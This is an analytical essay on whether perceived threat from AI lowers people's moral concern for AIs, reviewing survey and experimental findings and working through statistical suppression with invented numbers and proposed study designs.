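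Sentientists, who hold that a being matters morally because it is sentient, would apply the same principle to animals and AI. Someone who objects to factory farming because pigs suffer, but would accept the same suffering in a machine, needs to explain why the machine's suffering is different.

This argument is convincing, but people can accept it without believing that existing machines suffer, so it supports less than advocates for AI might hope. A sentientist who thinks there is a 1% chance that chatbots feel anything can reasonably spend nearly all of their effort on helping chickens.

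People who value life itself can reject the argument that concern for animals should extend to AI. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes valuing something for its own sake in humans but not in nonhumans as arguably an unfair bias, with human life and human welfare as examples. A person who values life should care about trees but has no reason to care about a computer, while a person who values welfare should care about a computer that can suffer but not about a tree.

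One respondent quoted by Sentience Institute in 2026 described AIs as "non-living tools that don't have the capacity to experience feelings". Because the respondent mentioned both that AIs aren't alive and that they can't feel, we can't tell what they would think of a machine that did have feelings. Another respondent favored fairness toward others, "whether human, animal, or AI."

A researcher could test which reason matters to a person by asking how much they care about a sponge, an animal with no nervous system, and about a machine that is certainly in agony. Someone who values life should care more about the sponge. Someone who cares about neither can't be relying on life alone or on suffering alone, and bias against the machine's material becomes a more likely explanation.

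Researchers could use the same differences to study whether concern transfers. They might show some participants a film about pigs, check that it raised concern for pigs, and then ask about trees and AIs described as sentient. If concern rose for the AIs but not the trees, participants were probably extending a principle about suffering. If it rose for the trees but not the AIs, that would suggest that they value life. A rise for all three would suggest a general change in mood or willingness to agree.

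Even if people extended all their concern for animals to AIs, it might not help AIs much, because people often fail to protect animals they believe can suffer. Pauketat and colleagues worry that people could accept that AIs are sentient and still deny them legal protection, as they do with farmed animals. In the 2024 national sample, 90% of respondents ate meat.

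## Whether perceived threat lowers moral concern

Many people feel threatened by AI, whereas few feel threatened by chickens. It seems natural to expect this threat to make people care less about how others treat AIs. This expectation comes mostly from research on conflict between human groups. Intergroup threat theory distinguishes realistic threat, which concerns a group's resources or safety, from identity (or symbolic) threat, which concerns its values or distinctiveness. A warehouse worker who expects a robot to take over the job feels realistic threat. A novelist whose readers can't tell a machine's prose from human prose may feel identity threat, even if the novels sell as well as before.

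Either kind of threat could lower moral concern. Caring about a competitor requires sacrifices, and it is easier to act against a rival whose interests don't seem to count. Identity threat might also change what people think machines can feel. Pauketat and colleagues mention an "AI effect," in which people who learn that AI shares some human attribute try harder to distinguish humans from AI. If they use feelings to make that distinction, they may become less willing to see feelings in a machine.

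People can fear something and still feel moral concern for it. A farmer who fears wolves may want to keep them out of the valley and still think it wrong to catch them in cruel traps. Likewise, someone who wants strict limits on AI may still think that an AI's suffering would matter.

Several experiments show that robots can evoke both kinds of threat. According to Pauketat and colleagues, Złotowski and colleagues (2017) found that people felt more threat to human uniqueness, identity, safety and resources when robots were autonomous. People also viewed robots in general more negatively and were more inclined to support halting robotics research. Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2016), cited by Pauketat and Anthis, found that robots evoked realistic threat when they outperformed humans on physical and mental tasks. These results are better evidence of what makes robots threatening than of how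 threat affects moral concern, since a person can oppose building more robots while wanting people to treat the existing ones well.

In the first experiment on Corion, the fictional assistant, autonomy raised both perceived harm (by 0.28 standard deviations) and agreement that AIs deserve good treatment (by 0.44), so a feature can raise threat and concern together. Threat may still have lowered concern, which might have risen even more without it.

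### Two meanings of suppression

Threat suppresses concern in the everyday sense if it makes people care less. Statistical suppression means that a predictor looks weaker than it is until the regression includes another variable that was masking it. Either kind of suppression can occur without the other.

An invented example shows how they can occur together. In it, each standard deviation of perceived mind directly raises moral concern by 0.5 standard deviations and raises threat by 0.4, while each standard deviation of threat lowers concern by 0.3. The link between perceived mind and threat is plausible, since people felt more uneasy about a supercomputer that had emotions, and Pauketat and colleagues cite a finding that an AI that can both think and feel is scarier than one that can only do one or the other.

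| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of perceived mind through threat | 0.4 × −0.3 | −0.12 |
| Total effect of perceived mind on concern | 0.5 − 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Link between threat and concern that comes from perceived mind | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Raw correlation between threat and concern | −0.3 + 0.20 | −0.10 |

In this example, threat lowers everyone's moral concern for AIs. Yet frightened people are only slightly less concerned than calm people, because they also tend to see more mind in AIs, which raises their concern. A survey of 283 people would have only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation between threat and concern if the true correlation were −0.10, as it is here. A regression that includes both predictors recovers their direct effects, which are 0.5 for perceived mind and −0.3 for threat.

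The suppression also shows in the variance explained. Threat alone explains 1% of the differences in concern and perceived mind alone about 14%, but together they explain 22%, more than the sum. Predictors that overlap in the ordinary way, like reading science fiction and seeing feeling in a household robot, explain less together than the sum of what each explains alone.

The same mechanism could be at work in the Corion experiment. If threat lowers concern at the rate in the example, the extra threat from autonomy would have reduced the effect on good treatment by about 0.08. Without that threat, the effect would have been 0.52 rather than the observed 0.44. Researchers could not detect this reduction from the observed effect alone.

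However, controlling for perceived mind can also create an effect that isn't there. Suppose that threat and concern are unrelated, but that each leads people to see more mind in AIs and has a correlation of 0.40 with perceived mind. Among people who see equal amounts of mind, those who feel less threat will then tend to have more concern, because threat explains less of the mind they see. A regression would give threat a coefficient of −0.19 even though threat has no effect on concern. The experiments in which helping or harming a robot changed its perceived mind make this a real possibility. And if threat lowers concern by making people deny that machines feel, as the AI effect might, controlling for perceived mind would remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

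### Threat in the 2021 survey

Pauketat and Anthis expected both kinds of threat to predict less moral concern. They measured each with three statements. One statement about realistic threat was that more people are losing their jobs as robots become common in daily life. The table shows the standardized coefficients for three outcomes.

| Outcome | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
|---|---|---|
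| Moral exclusion of AIs | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Mind seen in future AIs | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Moral expansiveness | 0.02 | 0.07 |

None of these was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The margin of error for the link between realistic threat and moral exclusion runs from about −0.04 to 0.15, so an effect as large as the 0.3 in the invented example is very unlikely, at least with the survey's other predictors held fixed.

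The regression for moral exclusion did not control for perceived mind, which could have masked an effect of threat. A rough check using the published results suggests that controlling for it would not give the hypothesis much support in this sample. Leaving perceived mind out changes the coefficient for threat by the link between threat and perceived mind multiplied by the link between perceived mind and exclusion. For identity threat, the link with perceived mind is 0.13. The link between perceived mind and exclusion is probably no larger in size than −0.58, the raw correlation between exclusion and the mind people expected future AIs to have. The product is about −0.08, so controlling for perceived mind would raise the coefficient for identity threat from 0.01 to about 0.09 at most. People who perceived more realistic threat saw slightly less mind, so the same control would reduce the coefficient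 for realistic threat from 0.06 to about zero.

The measure of identity threat is a bigger worry. Its Cronbach's alpha was only 0.50, which implies an average correlation of about 0.25 between the three statements. That much random error would shrink a true correlation of 0.30 with moral exclusion to about 0.20. A survey of this size would still detect a correlation of 0.20 about nine times out of ten, so random error alone is not a very good explanation for a coefficient of 0.01. But the three statements may not all have measured the same thing. A person could agree that robots are "challenging the very essence of what it means to be human" and find this exciting. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that identity threat from AI may not be a single, robust attitude.

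They also dropped one statement from each scale because it fitted poorly with the others. The one from the realistic threat scale was that robots and AIs "should be entitled to share the resources of humanity." Dropping it probably made the test fairer, because anyone who rejects that statement has already expressed low concern for AIs. Keeping it would have built some of the expected result into the scale.

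The regression also added threat at the same step as substratism, so threat's coefficient compares people who are equally biased against machines. If threat lowers moral concern by making people devalue machines, that coefficient leaves the effect out. For example, if each standard deviation of threat raised substratism by 0.2, it would raise exclusion by about 0.10 through substratism (0.2 times substratism's coefficient of 0.48), and threat's coefficient in the table would not include that increase.

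*Substratism* gives some support for such a link, reporting that scores on the newer scale were correlated with perceived threat from AI. But the correlation doesn't show which came first. People who already regard machines as mere tools may be especially alarmed when one starts giving orders. Substratism scores also partly reflect doubt that machines can feel, so the correlation may have little to do with how much people would care about a machine that could feel.

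The relationship between perceived threat and moral concern might also be curved. People who think AIs are little more than calculators may feel neither threat nor concern. People who take AIs more seriously may feel some of both, while those who are very frightened may turn against them. If concern were 2 out of 7 at low threat, 4 at moderate threat and 2 at high threat, with equal numbers of people at each end, an ordinary linear regression would give threat a coefficient of zero.

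Pauketat and Anthis tested for such a curve and found none for realistic threat. Identity threat had a curved relationship with four outcomes, including moral exclusion and support for AI rights policies, but they concluded that the analysis did not establish a clear pattern of either kind. The unreliable scale is a reason to be careful with these curves as well.

Pauketat and Anthis suggest that people answering a questionnaire may see AIs as harmless unless they have just read, for instance, about AIs replacing workers or surpassing human creativity. Fewer people would have had such stories in mind in 2021 than now, so the weak coefficients may not hold today.

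### More blurring of the line and more comfort

In Study 4 of *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas and colleagues changed people's views about robot minds and then measured perceived threat. They randomly assigned 200 people to watch a professor argue that robots either could or could not have conscious minds like humans. To strengthen the effect, participants then wrote about why the arguments were probably true. Next, they saw a picture of the humanoid robot Erica and read that such robots were approaching perfect human-likeness and already worked in shops, restaurants and hotels.

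The table shows average answers on scales from 0 to 10.

| | Robots can't have minds | Robots can have minds |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that robots could have conscious minds | 3.02 | 6.36 |
| Comfort in a store with such robots | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Comfort in a restaurant with such robots | 3.71 | 5.19 |
| Interest in the robot as a companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |
| Threat to human distinctiveness | 4.08 | 5.06 |
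| Threat to jobs | 6.35 | 6.09 |
| Threat to safety | 4.33 | 4.21 |

The argument for robot minds made people see robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness, but not to jobs or safety. People still became more comfortable with the robots. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people's preference for robots with humanlike inner qualities outweighed the threat.

This is good evidence that people can feel more identity threat without reacting worse overall, but the threat may still have had an effect. Threat rose by about 0.35 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of threat reduced comfort by 0.3, the increase would have lowered comfort in the store by about 0.10 standard deviations, and the observed 0.45 rise in comfort would have been about 0.55 without it.

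The distinctiveness question is also a doubtful measure of felt threat. Participants rated how far the robot seemed to "blur the line between humans and machines." Anyone who has just accepted that robots can have conscious minds should think the line is blurrier, whether or not this bothers them, so some of the rise from 4.08 to 5.06 may just reflect that belief.

The study had no group that watched neither video, so the video against robot minds may have lowered comfort rather than the other video raising it. Participants found the video against robot minds more convincing (6.82 compared with 5.82). The study was not preregistered, and it measured comfort, which can change independently of moral concern.

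One question came somewhat closer to measuring moral concern. Participants chose which of two organizations should receive a $1 donation, and one option was the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots. Of those who watched the video in favor of robot minds, 50% chose the society, compared with 40% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants had also read that the society works to advance the development of humanlike robots, so they may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to preventing cruelty.

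### Risky ways to treat an AI

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) found that perceived risk was one of the main predictors of which uses of AI people consider acceptable. This seems at first to be evidence on threat. The survey covered 100 actions, 20 of which were ways of treating an AI. Each of the 589 participants, all in the United States, rated 12 actions and ticked any of five qualities that applied, such as "It is risky" or "It is dishonest."

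Across the 20 ways of treating an AI, the predicted acceptability of an action that everybody called risky was about two points lower on a seven-point scale than that of an action nobody called risky, with the other qualities held fixed (coefficient −2.01). Dishonesty and unnaturalness had somewhat larger coefficients, at about −2.7 each.

| Treatment | Acceptability (1 to 7) | Called it risky |
|---|---|---|
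| Thanking an AI assistant and being courteous to it | 6.01 | 0% |
| Shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing | 5.24 | 29% |
| Deleting an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 | 15% |
| Respecting an AI's requests about its working conditions | 4.17 | 23% |
| Being consistently rude to a voice assistant | 2.82 | 20% |
| Forcing an AI to work beyond its safety parameters | 1.61 | 93% |

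In this survey, risk refers to the action rather than the AI, and the listed actions include both kind and harsh treatment. Rejecting an action as risky can therefore give an AI more protection, as when people reject forcing it beyond its safety parameters, or less, as when they reject respecting its requests. A single coefficient for risk can't separate these cases, so it provides almost no evidence about whether threat lowers moral concern.

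The individual items are more useful. The harsh treatment that people most often called risky was also one of the least acceptable, which suggests that fear can lead people to treat AIs better, if only to protect themselves. But respecting requests about working conditions was both the riskiest and the least acceptable of the six clearly kind treatments. With so few items this may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if people object less to being courteous to AIs than to making concessions to them.

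Perceived threat also doesn't seem necessary for low moral concern. Most people did not call it risky to shut down an AI that claimed to be conscious, and they found the shutdown more acceptable than respecting an AI's requests about its working conditions. Many of them probably didn't believe the AI's claim, and if so, they could disregard the AI without fearing it.

### Rising worry and falling respect

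The national trends seem to better support the idea that perceived threat lowers moral concern. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of Americans who think AIs may harm future generations rose by 13 percentage points, while the share who think sentient AIs deserve respect fell by 11.

The rise in worry is probably too small to explain the whole fall in respect, though. If the 13% who became worried account for all 11 points of the fall, becoming worried must have made them about 85 percentage points less likely to favor respect. Hardly any change of opinion has an effect that large. If it made them 30 points less likely, still a large effect, it would explain about 4 of the 11 points. Threat could explain more if people who were already worried in 2021 became much more worried, which a question that only counts agreement would miss.

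The early part of the trend also fits poorly with the idea that threat lowers concern. Perceived harm rose between 2021 and 2023, as Pauketat and colleagues note, but so did concern for some kinds of AI. If the idea is right, something else must have raised concern in those years, or the effect of threat must take time to appear.

At least three other explanations are plausible. The first is that the same events caused both changes. A person who is sick of low-quality AI content may become more likely to agree that AI is harmful and less likely to say anything nice about it, without the first attitude causing the second. If so, respect should also have fallen among people who don't feel threatened by AI.

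Second, people may now picture something different when they read "sentient AI". In 2021, many would have thought of a film character, perhaps one they were fond of. By 2026, they may have been thinking of a chatbot that a company sells by subscription. If so, concern should have fallen less for exact digital copies of human brains than for sentient AI, since few people have come across anything like such a copy. The survey also covers these copies, so researchers can check.

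Finally, the hostility may cause the worry. Someone who has turned against AI for any reason, such as politics or loyalty to illustrator friends, will find it easy to agree that AIs "may" be harmful.

The trends are consistent with the idea that perceived threat lowers moral concern, but they would probably look much the same if it didn't. For now, rising fear is little more than a reasonable first guess about the cause of the decline.

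### How to find out

A panel study would be clearly better than surveying new people each time. Researchers could ask the same few thousand people every six months about realistic threat, identity threat, perceived mind and moral concern, and compare each person's answers with their usual ones. If threat lowers concern, people who feel unusually threatened in one wave should show less concern than usual in the next. If hostility comes first, concern should drop before threat rises. They should also ask about events between waves, such as losing work to AI, because an event could affect both attitudes at different speeds and make one look like the cause of the other.

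Only an experiment can rule that out, but it is hard to raise perceived threat without also changing how much of a mind people see in AI. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* reports that learning about platforms where AI agents talk only to each other made people see AI as more of an existential threat, especially if they used AI heavily. Describing these platforms might be a good way to raise perceived threat, but agents that talk among themselves may also seem to have more of a mind. That could increase moral concern and cancel out a decrease caused by threat.

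A better experiment would describe the same AI to everyone, including that it can feel distress, and vary only how it affects humans. One group might read that its owner plans to use it to replace half the staff at companies like the participant's. Another might read that readers prefer its poems about grief to those by human poets, and a third that it does work nobody has been able to hire people for. The descriptions shouldn't present any of this as the AI's choice, because people may withdraw concern from a wrongdoer for reasons other than fear.

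Participants would then rate how wrong it is to cause the AI an hour of distress for no purpose. They would also say whether it should be able to own property or refuse work. Threat might make people much less willing to give an AI power while hardly changing their view of pointless cruelty. In that case it would be wrong to say that threat lowers moral concern, even though answers to a general question about AI rights would seem to support that claim. The researchers should also ask participants how much they think the AI can feel, to see whether the group that read about the poems was less willing to believe in its distress.

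The experiment would have to be large. If the job story raised threat by half a standard deviation and each standard deviation of threat lowered concern by 0.3, concern would fall by only 0.15 standard deviations. Detecting that with 80% probability takes about 700 people in each group. The first Corion experiment was probably too small to detect a similar effect. People who thought AIs were more harmful were much more likely to support bans on advanced AI (a correlation of 0.51), and autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations, but it had no significant effect on support for bans. Even if perceived harm caused the whole correlation, that rise would have increased support by only about 0.14 standard deviations, which an experiment with 254 people in total would miss about four times out of five.
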